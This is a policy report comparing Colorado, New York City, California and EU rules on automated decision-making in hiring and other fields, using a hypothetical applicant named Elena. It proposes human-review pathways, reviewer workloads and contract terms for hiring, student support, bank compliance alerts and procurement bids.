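Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer could not explain Elena's rejection simply by telling her that she fell short of its internal standards. If a score was a principal reason for the rejection, the employer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. The employer would break the law if it could not explain accurately why the tool had influenced the decision. A company that buys a ranking tool it does not understand would struggle to do so for any of the 360 people. The October draft still required employers to disclose scores and the main reasons.

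Vendors must give deployers a description of the tool's intended and inappropriate uses, its known limitations, and the kinds of data used to train it, along with instructions for human review. The employer remains responsible for notifying the applicant, even when a staffing firm ran the software.

The right to correction covers only facts. If the tool misread Elena's employment dates, she can have them corrected, but she cannot demand a new score, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores. Her best chance of changing the result is to ask for the human review at the same time.

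An employer that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence. Relevant factors include the cost, the potential harm to the applicant and whether qualified staff are available, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). If one in ten of the 360 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 12 hours, and the employer would struggle to show that this was commercially unreasonable. If all 360 asked, the reviews would take 120 hours, and the employer would have a stronger argument.

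Timing may limit the value of a review more than cost does. The October draft gave employers 45 days to complete one, in addition to the 30 days for the explanation, and the job could be filled before then. It also required employers to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected someone's data, but this will not help a person who receives the letter after somebody else has started work.

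### What Colorado repealed, and the case that could block the rest

SB 26-189 replaced a broader act from 2024 that never took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what the state dropped:

- a duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination;
- a risk management programme for deployers;
- an annual impact assessment;
- a duty to report to the attorney general within 90 days;
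- a legal defence for companies that followed a recognised framework and found and fixed their own violations.

The repealed duties would have made employers look for unfair patterns before an applicant complained. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know both why she was rejected and whether the tool ranks some groups lower than others. Elena can learn from her letter why she ranked 212th, but not whether the tool ranks women lower than men. New York's audit would show a gap between groups, but not why any one applicant was rejected.

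Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Elena cannot sue under this law, but she can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. In such a case, courts must divide fault between the vendor and the deployer. A vendor is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised, configured or agreed to, so its marketing may become evidence. The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

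It is unclear when the attorney general can begin enforcement. The AI company xAI sued him over the 2024 act on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case in support of xAI, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A court order of 27 April, which both sides requested, bars him from pursuing violations of the old act or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's planned request to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to file that request. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December 2026. But according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the rules do not become final until 20 days after publication, so the period may end later.

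On this wording, if the judge ruled on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could never pursue a violation that occurred before 16 March, including the employer's failure to send Elena an explanation by 3 March. Companies still have to comply from 1 January, and the order does not affect discrimination lawsuits.

### The European Union: duties that depend on the use

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by what people use them for. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, which include three of the kinds of decision in this report:

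- **Employment:** targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, and deciding on promotion or dismissal.
- **Education:** deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, and assessing what level of education someone can access.
- **Public benefits:** evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming them.

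A system on the EU AI Act's high-risk list can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by predicted suitability profiles them.

Vendors carry the heavier load, since they must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must:

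- follow the vendor's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- monitor the system, and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell applicants and others that they are subject to the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

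Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher if it is a large company.

Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most of these systems. They must describe the process in which they will use the AI, the people it may harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This requirement comes closer to a responsibility pathway than anything else in the three laws. A private employer like Elena's does not have to do this assessment.

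None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and official guidelines. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk label, so it will probably start on the same day.

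Even then, the Act's high-risk rules will generally cover a system already on the market only if somebody significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The tool that ranked Elena in February 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years if its vendor didn't significantly change it. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission reads this ban as covering job interviews.

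### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In February 2027, Elena would still have rights in Europe under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An employer might argue that a recruiter made the decision, and the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a similar argument on 7 December 2023.

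The case began when a lender refused a German woman, known as OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but it treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender chose whether to lend.

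The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected her. The Court also noted that, under SCHUFA's reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know the method. People who apply through Workday face much the same problem, since Workday stores data that only the employer has a right to release.

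The same reasoning fits Elena's ranking. Everyone below 40th place was rejected, so the rank settled the outcome even though a person sent the rejections. The 40 people whose files the recruiter read have a weaker claim. But the ruling does not specify how much reliance counts as "strongly", and a national court would have to examine how the recruiter worked.

Responsibility may also fall on a different party in hiring. SCHUFA scored people for its own business, but a recruitment vendor often processes applications on the employer's behalf. The employer would then usually be the one that made the automated decision, and it could not shift responsibility to its vendor.

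Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the Court added that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

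### Legal tests for human review

Some of these laws do not apply when a qualified person reviews the decision, while others require the organisation to provide human review of the decisions they cover. California takes the first approach. Its rules, which existing users must follow from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a human reviewer counts only if they have certain knowledge and authority (Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026)).

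| Law | Can a reviewer take the tool outside the main rules? | What the reviewer needs or must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York City | Yes, if the output does not outweigh every other factor | No standard |
| California | Yes | Understand and evaluate the output, consider relevant information, have authority to change the decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the reviewer does not draw strongly on the output | Real influence over the outcome |
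| Colorado | No | Authority to override, training, primary evidence, an understanding of the output, and no defaulting to it |
| EU AI Act | No, if the system profiles people | Competence, training, authority and support, including awareness of automation bias |

When a law exempts decisions that a person reviews, employers have a reason to overstate that review. Some employers who spoke to Britain's ICO did overstate it, though they probably believed what they said. Colorado avoids this problem by applying its duties whether or not a person was involved.

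Colorado's definition is also the most specific, since the reviewer must look at the evidence and not just accept the output. Proving that a reviewer did this is difficult, and frequent overrides are poor evidence of it, as the European Commission's experiment showed. A better test would be whether reviewers reached a view before they saw the score. Colorado does not require employers to record this, and its examples of records are mostly about the software, such as version numbers and change logs. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked the state to require records of what reviewers considered.

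None of the five tests sets a minimum time for a review. The "support" required by the AI Act could include time, but a company can meet the wording of the other tests while giving its reviewers only a few seconds per file.

### Elena's options in each place

The table shows how each law applies to the rejection of 1 February 2027. In the AI Act column, the rejection instead happens a year later, with a tool that the Act covers.

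| | New York City | Colorado | EU, under the GDPR | EU, under the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the ranking | Audit less than a year old; notice by mid-January | Public or individual notice | Privacy information, including the logic of any automated decision | Employer tells her that it uses the system |
| After the rejection | Nothing | Written explanation by 3 March | Answer to a request for her data within a month, or three if complex | Explanation on request, with no fixed deadline |
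| Another look | She may ask for a different process; the employer may refuse | If she asks on 3 March, a result by 17 April under the October draft | Human intervention and a chance to contest | No separate right to a new decision |
| Where she can complain | The city's consumer and worker agency | The attorney general, subject to the court order | Data protection authority, or a court, which can award damages | National market surveillance authority |

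Colorado's law gives Elena the most without her having to ask, because she receives an explanation automatically. The GDPR gives her the strongest remedies, but she first has to suspect that software was involved. In New York, she would have to notice a sentence in a job advertisement before applying, and knowing about the tool would not get her application reconsidered.

In Colorado, the employer would have to keep its records until at least February 2030. Under the AI Act, it could delete the logs after six months unless another law required it to keep them longer. Elena might not have gathered enough information to bring a claim by then.

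### What falls outside

Most of the cases in the earlier sections would escape at least one of these laws.

| Use of AI | New York City | Colorado | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking job applicants | Covered if the rank carries the most weight | Covered | High-risk |
| Warning that a student may drop out | Outside | Outside if it leads only to routine support | Unclear |
| Flagging welfare applications for investigation | Outside | May be outside, as fraud prevention | Probably high-risk |
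| Money-laundering alerts in a bank | Outside | Outside | Not listed as high-risk |
| Choosing suppliers or cancelling contracts | Outside | Outside | Not listed as high-risk |

Colorado's law covers public benefits but excludes technology used for fraud prevention. An agency could argue that the exclusion applies to a welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check because it only picks applications to investigate. Under the AI Act, however, the model would probably count as evaluating eligibility. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and the final version may settle cases like this.

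Financial crime has its own rules, including the EU's requirement for human intervention before a bank closes an account by automated means. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Colorado's law excludes anti-money-laundering controls and does not require disclosures that would compromise them. A bank would have to explain its decision if it closed an account because of a credit score, but not if it closed the account over a money-laundering alert.

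The laws don't cover supplier selection because they protect individuals, and most bidders are companies. Companies usually have more money and better lawyers than a job applicant, and bidders for public contracts can challenge an award. A self-employed cleaner who loses a contract because of a low AI score may be in no better position than Elena, but Colorado's employment rules cover only work that could make someone an employee.

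### Lighter or stricter duties

Businesses have a reasonable complaint about timing, because Colorado adopted its rules six weeks before they were due to apply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules, or for staged deadlines, and for a published estimate of the costs. The attorney general had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind the attorney general later. The court order now gives companies some of the extra time they wanted, but they cannot plan around it because nobody knows when it will end.

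The more lasting disagreement is about which tools the law should cover. Crenshaw asked the state to narrow its presumption of material influence to match the act's own standard. If the threshold is so low that nearly every tool triggers a letter, people may stop reading the letters, and employers may abandon software that works better than their recruiters. Heavy duties on official tools could also push recruiters towards public chatbots. Barnes & Thornburg warn that some recruiters may already be using these without their employer's knowledge.

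Under New York's high threshold, employers decide for themselves whether their recruiters' judgement outweighs the software, and nearly all of them publish nothing. Colorado's presumption is a better rule because only the employer has the evidence of how it made the decision. Colorado could reduce the burden on employers by requiring less detail in letters about minor decisions, without letting them exempt themselves from the law.

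Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, pressed Colorado for stricter rules in October. The evidence from New York suggests that more duties would achieve little without more enforcement. Colorado gave its Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would take less than half of one employee's time. That may cover writing the rules, but it will not pay for many investigations, and applicants cannot sue under the act. Allowing them to sue would make the duties harder to ignore, but it would also invite lawsuits over trivial errors in letters. It would be cheaper for the state to pick employers at random and ask to see their letters and review records, and this would not depend on applicants knowing enough to complain.

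## What a clear pathway would look like in each of the four fields

The laws in New York City, Colorado and the EU leave most daily arrangements, such as who reads a flag, how soon, and who can switch the tool off, to the organisation. Published frameworks offer a starting point. Kelley (2026), in *Responsible AI Governance Starts With Ownership*, advises employers to list every use of AI, give each one a decision owner, and agree before launch when someone should step in and who that will be. She warns that teams with vague triggers end up arguing about ownership during an incident. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, asks for documented roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

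These frameworks are general, so each organisation still has to work out the details. The four pathways below are examples. Their time and error limits are judgements that an organisation would adjust, unless a law or a named source sets them.

Each pathway names an owner for the tool, for the threshold and for each decision. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, which is under review because of a change in the law, describes similar roles: a product manager who looks after the system throughout its life, an "implementer" who uses its output, compliance staff and senior management. It allows one person to fill several roles in a small organisation. The separate owner for the threshold is an inference from the cases, where the threshold often affected the outcome more than any reviewer did.

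### Who would notice a mistake

The four fields need different pathways mainly because mistakes come to light in different ways.

| Field | Typical harm | Who is likely to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Nobody reads a good application | The applicant, if the employer explains the rejection |
| Student support | Help never comes | Usually nobody |
| Bank compliance | The bank investigates an innocent customer or misses a launderer | The customer notices a frozen account but may never learn of a report; nobody notices a missed launderer |
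| Bids | The weaker bid wins | The losing bidder, who can protest but may not know how the agency reached its findings |

Where people can object to a decision, the organisation can rely partly on appeals to find mistakes, provided it gives people reasons for the decision and enough time to appeal. Where they can't, it has to look for mistakes itself, especially among the cases the tool passed over.

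### Screening applicants

This pathway would suit an employer with 400 applications for a job.

| Question | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Set the order in which recruiters read applications for one job |
| Excluded uses | Rejecting anyone on the score; reusing it for other vacancies, pay or promotion |
| What the output may trigger unaided | A place in the reading queue |
| Who decides, and on what | A recruiter reads the application and records a provisional view before seeing the score |
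| Escalation | A second recruiter reads the file within five working days if the tool could not score it, or if the score and the first recruiter's view differ sharply |
| Owners | Tool: head of recruitment. Reading order: HR director. Each rejection: hiring manager |
| Record | Score, software version, provisional view, final decision and reason, kept for three years as in Colorado |
| Appeal | A recruiter new to the case reviews it within ten working days, if possible before the employer fills the job |
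| Switching off | The tool fails a test on pairs of CVs, or produces a gap between groups that the employer cannot justify |

The provisional view comes first because participants in the American experiment copied a biased AI almost exactly when candidates were close. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision first when a task is not urgent. However, the reading order partly reveals the score, since a recruiter will guess that the last files scored badly. The employer could mix 40 low-scoring files into the first day's reading without saying which they are. If recruiters advance many of them, the tool is ranking people badly. This check is an inference, and no published framework recommends it, but it would take very little extra work.

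At five minutes a file, 400 applications take 33 hours to read. The 10,000 applications in the ICO's example would take 833 hours, or nearly 24 weeks of one recruiter's time. At least in the UK, a company that will never read them all should accept that the software is making the decisions and provide the safeguards the ICO expects. Its pathway would let the tool reject applicants below a threshold, and the employer would tell them that the tool had rejected them. EU law restricts such decisions more tightly.

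Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the employer would have to act on a request for human review within one month, or three if the case is complex. The reviewer should see all the data the system used and anything the applicant adds. Ten working days is a better target in hiring, because the job may be gone after a month. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. A high reversal rate is therefore a sensible trigger for switching the tool off.

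The condition about gaps between groups requires the employer to check for those gaps. The ICO found that only a few employers regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias. Employers may soon have a stronger reason to do so, because the ICO must write a statutory code on AI. Courts will have to take that code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

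### Routing students to support

A school district's pathway has to make sure that something happens after the flag.

| Question | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Choose which students a counsellor contacts first about extra help |
| Excluded uses | Discipline; placing students in easier courses; quoting a percentage to families; showing the label to teachers or police |
| What the output may trigger unaided | A task on a named counsellor's list, with a due date |
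| Who decides, and on what | The counsellor, after checking current attendance and grades and talking to the student |
| Escalation | The principal takes over tasks still open after ten school days; a student with no score gets a manual check |
| Owners | Tool: the district's data manager. Threshold: the director of student services. Each student's case: the counsellor |
| Record | Date of contact, help offered, whether the student took it up, and what changed |
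| Appeal | Families can correct the data or decline help; any student, parent or teacher can ask for help without a flag |
| Switching off | A yearly review finds that students with a flag got no more help than similar students without one |

The pathway includes a due date and a role for the principal because in Wisconsin the state supplied the labels and nobody had to act on them. The director of student services owns the threshold because that person can also pay for tutors and counsellors. If the data manager owned it, the district could double the number of flags without adding anyone to respond to them.

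An ordinary appeal is little use to a student the software missed, because there is no decision to appeal against. Instead, students have the right to ask for help without being flagged. Each term, the counsellor should also check for unflagged students who have failed a course or missed a tenth of their classes, since these signs don't depend on the software.

Excluding some uses of the label keeps it from harming the students it is meant to help. A teacher who sees the label might expect less of the student, so a counsellor can say that the student needs support without revealing the label. In the UK, using scores to place students in courses could also create legal duties, because the ICO says an automated decision can be significant if it affects access to education.

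An alert about suicide or violence needs its own pathway, because ten school days would be too long to wait. A trained school staff member should immediately read it in context and decide whom to call. The school must still obey laws on reporting threats to the police, such as Tennessee's.

eCampus News' *Intentional governance*, an essay about universities, argues that committees provide expertise but cannot replace leaders who are accountable. It describes how the burden of proof can shift until staff ask why they would override a recommendation, and no longer ask which decision serves the institution's purpose. In a school, a support team can discuss a student, but one counsellor's name should be on the task.

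### Reviewing compliance alerts

The bank's pathway covers ranking alerts and closing the least suspicious ones.

| Question | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Put the most suspicious alerts first and close the lowest-scoring ones |
| Excluded uses | Closing or freezing accounts; sending reports to the authorities; credit and marketing decisions |
| What the output may trigger unaided | A place in the queue; closing an alert below the threshold; holding one payment for up to one working day |
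| Who decides, and on what | An analyst closes the alert or passes it on, after seeing the transactions, any explanation from the customer and the facts that count against suspicion |
| Escalation | An investigator takes over after five working days; the compliance officer gets the case by day 20, or immediately if laundering is continuing |
| Owners | Tool: head of transaction monitoring. Threshold and reports: compliance officer. Account closures: a senior manager outside the compliance team |
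| Record | The same for closed alerts as for reported ones, kept for at least five years |
| Appeal | None against a report; a customer can challenge an account closure, and a reviewer inside the bank checks the whole file |
| Switching off | Automatic closing stops if a sample finds more missed cases than the bank agreed in advance to accept |

Day 20 leaves the compliance officer ten days before the usual American deadline. The limit on what software may do unaided is based on Dutch advice to public bodies. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that these bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and that they should reassess that risk periodically. An official answer from the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, adds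 that staff may ask questions or gather information in response to the selection, but that a human must handle the case before there are any consequences for the person.

That advice was for bodies such as the tax office, so applying it to banks is an inference, but it fits because the ICO also says freezing someone's account over possible fraud can be a significant decision. Holding a single payment for a day is a compromise that gives the bank time to ask the customer about it.

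A different person is responsible for account closures because closing an account harms the customer more directly than filing a report does. The senior manager can judge the closure on the transactions without knowing whether the bank has filed a report.

A bank that closes alerts automatically would be unusual. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, puts the share of automated decision-making uses in UK finance that are fully autonomous at 2%. The safeguard is to check a sample of closed alerts, and the sample size should be set as a number of alerts rather than a percentage. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example rate. At that rate, a small bank that closes 500 alerts a month would check 50, and if 0.5% of its closures were wrong, the sample would contain no errors more than three-quarters of the time. Such a bank could check every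 closed alert for the first few months, or not close alerts automatically.

### Evaluating bids

For bids, the safest use of AI is one whose mistakes an evaluator can check by opening the proposal.

| Question | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Check that each bid contains the required documents, and find passages relevant to each criterion |
| Excluded uses | Rating bids; writing strengths or weaknesses; comparing bidders; trying out a new tool on a live competition |
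| What the output may trigger unaided | A note to the contracting officer that a document seems to be missing |
| Who decides, and on what | Evaluators read the whole bid and write each finding with a page reference; the selection authority sees the findings and a list of any AI use |
| Escalation | The board's chair settles any finding that its cited page does not support; an evaluator who has used another AI tool tells the contracting officer within one working day |
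| Owners | Tool: the agency's head of procurement systems. Document checks: contracting officer. Each finding: the evaluator who signs it. The award: the selection authority |
| Record | Every AI output, with its time, software version and recipients, kept until any protest or lawsuit ends |
| Appeal | The agency explains its use of AI to losing bidders, who can protest |
| Switching off | One invented passage stops the tool for that competition, and staff recheck every bid |

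The page references come from the White Sands case, where the Army withdrew a weakness because it was based on the wrong section of the bid. With the record, the court would have had answers to most of its questions about who received the AI reports and when.

The ban on AI-written findings is a judgement that a reasonable agency could dispute, because a model might apply the criteria more consistently than a board of tired evaluators. Such an agency should test the tool on finished competitions and publish the results before using it to write findings. Until then, the reason for the ban is that a hundred convincing paragraphs are harder to check than a list of page numbers. Even with a search tool, evaluators still have to read each bid in full, because a tool that misses a good passage in one bid disadvantages that company without leaving an obvious error.

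The rule about other tools will work only if evaluators can safely admit to using them. An evaluator who expects to be punished for pasting a bid into a chatbot will say nothing, and the agency may learn of it from a losing bidder's lawyers. If the evaluator admits it before the award, the finding can be rewritten in an hour or two, which costs much less than a lawsuit.

### How many flags two reviewers can handle

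A pathway fails if it gives reviewers more work than they can do. Suppose a tool produces 400 flags a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 133 hours a week, which would need nearly four full-time reviewers at 35 hours each, and with only two reviewers, each flag would get about ten minutes.

The organisation can hire two more people, let the reviewers rush, or raise the threshold until there are only 210 flags, which two people can review properly. Suppose that 60 of the 400 flags are real problems, that 45 of these are among the 210 highest-scoring flags, and that a reviewer recognises 90% of real problems when spending 20 minutes on each flag but only 60% when spending ten.

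| Choice | Flags reviewed | Minutes each | Real problems found | People flagged wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two reviewers, same threshold | 400 | 10 | 36 | 340 |
| Two reviewers, higher threshold | 210 | 20 | about 41 | 165 |
| Four reviewers, same threshold | 400 | 20 | 54 | 340 |

With two reviewers, the higher threshold finds more problems and wrongly flags about half as many people. But if reviewers recognised more than about 68% of the problems in a rushed ten-minute review, the lower threshold would find more. The organisation can measure how many problems reviewers recognise by giving them old cases with known answers and varying the time allowed.

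The extra reviewers would find 13 or 14 more problems a week for about 63 hours of extra work, or nearly five hours for each problem. That may be worth the time if they are cases of serious fraud, but may not be if most are clerical errors. The threshold's owner should make this comparison in writing and accept responsibility for the 15 real problems that fall below the higher threshold.

Even 210 flags is optimistic, because nobody reviews files for 35 hours a week. If meetings, training and leave take up a fifth of the time, two reviewers can handle 168 flags. If they also check 20 randomly chosen files that the tool did not flag, they have time for 148 flags. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during reviews. The Dutch data protection authority also says time pressure can change decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input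 on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the finished Dutch guidelines in July 2025.

An employer that uses scores only to set the reading order doesn't need a threshold, but it does need enough recruiters to read every application. A bank can't raise its threshold just because its team is small, since its duty to report suspicious activity doesn't depend on staffing. For student support, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the benefits of screening more people with those of predicting better, and concludes that prediction is not always the most important part. A district with too few counsellors may gain more from hiring another than from buying a more accurate model. Limited staff is less of a problem in procurement, because an agency usually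 knows how many bids it has received and can set aside enough time to read them all.

### What the contract should settle

Vendors and deployers can divide the work, but the deployer remains responsible to the people affected. The ICO says that an organisation that buys an AI system is still primarily responsible for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation. Kelley compares the vendor to a bank, which must secure its vault, and the deployer to a customer, who is responsible for overdrawing an account or giving away a password. The comparison is a little generous to vendors, because bank customers can see their balance, but an employer may be unable to see how a tool weighs its applicants.

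Public contracts rarely deal with this. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Kim and Kesari studied AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These percentages don't show how many agencies lack protection, because one good clause on accountability may be enough. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an agency that signs a poor one may be bound by it for years.

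A contract for any of the four pathways should cover at least these points:

| Subject | Vendor | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | States what the tool is for and advertises it only for that | Uses it only for the written purpose |
| Testing | Supplies error rates, including by group, and the data behind them | Tests the tool on its own cases before launch |
| Changes | Gives notice before changing the model | Tests again and retrains its reviewers |
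| Records | Returns any person's output within a few days of a request | Gives permission in advance and answers the person |
| Faults | Reports known faults to every customer | Reports wrong outputs to the vendor |
| Stopping | Lets the deployer switch the tool off without a penalty | Keeps a manual process ready |

The row on records comes from the Workday case, in which the vendor stored the data without the right to release it and some employers sent people back to the vendor. The row on testing addresses Workday's ability to keep its own bias tests confidential. The retraining follows the EDPS checklist, which warns that a change in a system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

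Vendors' assurances need checking. The ICO audited several providers and developers of recruitment tools in 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations for improving their compliance with the law, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

A small employer can't negotiate these terms with a large software company. Kim and Kesari propose standard clauses based on the risk management framework of NIST, the US government's standards institute, together with stricter review for riskier purchases and compulsory fact sheets from vendors. States could also buy jointly to gain more bargaining power. But a joint contract with weak terms would spread those terms to every state and town that adopted it, so the first buyer's lawyers would have a lot of influence.

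### Cost and delay

A business can fairly object that all this is expensive. Among larger UK firms, 34% already name compliance with regulation as a top barrier to adopting AI, according to the ICO's impact assessment. The ICO expects the benefits of its guidance to outweigh the costs, but this is an early assessment of its own proposal, and a written pathway would go further than the guidance in several ways.

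Much of the time goes to reading files, which an organisation must already do if it claims that people make its decisions. An employer that reads only 40 of 400 applications saves 30 hours, but its claim is then untrue. It may still prefer to save the time, but it should then say that the software is deciding. The writing need not take long. The EDPS accepts lighter arrangements for lower risks, and a tool that only reminds students of deadlines could have a half-page pathway.

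Delay is a better objection, because a review that takes three weeks can harm the person it is meant to protect. A student may miss a term, or a good applicant may accept another job. The pathways above therefore let the software act at once on steps that are easy to undo, such as ordering a queue, and make people responsible for steps that are hard to undo, such as rejecting an applicant or closing an account. Kelley similarly says that business leaders can move quickly if the impact is low and reversible.

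She also argues that people can't keep pace with AI agents that take many actions in a row, and suggests that other agents could check the effects and permissions of each proposed action. Kelley works for an AI security company, so she has an interest in automated controls, but she is right about the speed. An agent that screened applicants, sent offers and started background checks would act faster than a recruiter could read each step. But a hiring manager can still approve each offer, since an employer makes far fewer offers than it receives applications. Software checks make sense for the earlier steps, with a person testing samples of them.

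### A named owner as a scapegoat

Green (2022), quoted on an EDPS event page, argues that oversight policies move responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to the people who operate the system. Naming an owner for a decision could make this worse by giving everyone else someone to blame.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that got different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS report describes excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. Naming each adviser as the decision owner would have exposed them to blame without giving them more control over the result.

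Each person named in a pathway should have the power to match their responsibility. The EDPS checklist calls for a formal right to halt the whole system over a suspected fault, without fear of reprisal. It also calls for failures to lead to an investigation of causes, which would start with questions such as why the reviewer had so many alerts. In the pathways above, the person who sets the threshold is senior to the reviewers and answers for their workload. A reviewer should also be able to refuse a case in writing when there isn't time to do it properly. That last rule is an inference, and it would work only with a manager's support.

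A reviewer who had 20 minutes and all the evidence, but cleared the file without opening it, should still be held responsible. If the organisation allowed only two minutes, the person who set the workload should be held responsible first.

### Paperwork without effect

An organisation can still write an excellent pathway and ignore it. DLA Piper, commenting on the EDPS checklist, warns that a policy may say a person is "in the loop" when the real workflow gives that person little time or information. Self-reports don't help much to reveal this, as the ICO's talks with employers showed. In a UK government survey that the ICO's impact assessment cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight.

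Agreement rates are ambiguous too. According to the EDPS report, an external audit of VioGén, which Spain uses to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate doesn't show whether the officers trusted a good tool or approved its results without much thought.

Planted errors show more clearly whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners whether they caught them. A bank or employer could do the same by adding 20 wrong recommendations to 400 real ones. If the reviewers catch 17, the review probably works. If they catch five, it is mostly a formality. The organisation has to remove the fake cases before they affect anyone, and at 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes about seven hours.

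### Whether ownership rules improve decisions

There is little direct evidence that a named owner or a written escalation rule leads to better decisions. The closest thing to a trial of this is the American study of the EWIMS procedure in schools. The gains it found may have come from making a team responsible for at-risk students, but the study did not test that separately.

Kelley describes a scheduling system that looked efficient until staff from several departments examined its outputs and found that it disproportionately gave certain demographic groups the least desirable shifts. She credits people who understood the effects on workers and had the power to object before launch. This is one practitioner's account of a success, with no comparison to companies that lacked such people.

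The evidence is better for some of the measures an owner would put in place. The EDPS report cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less blindly afterwards, whereas a warning alone made no difference to the Italian and German professionals. Training for reviewers should therefore include real mistakes made by the tool they will use, and the owner needs to keep a file of those mistakes.

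The experience of Poland's advisers is evidence that formal authority can achieve very little by itself. A school district or a bank could test how much named owners and time limits add by introducing them in a randomly chosen half of its schools or branches and comparing how many planted errors each half caught.
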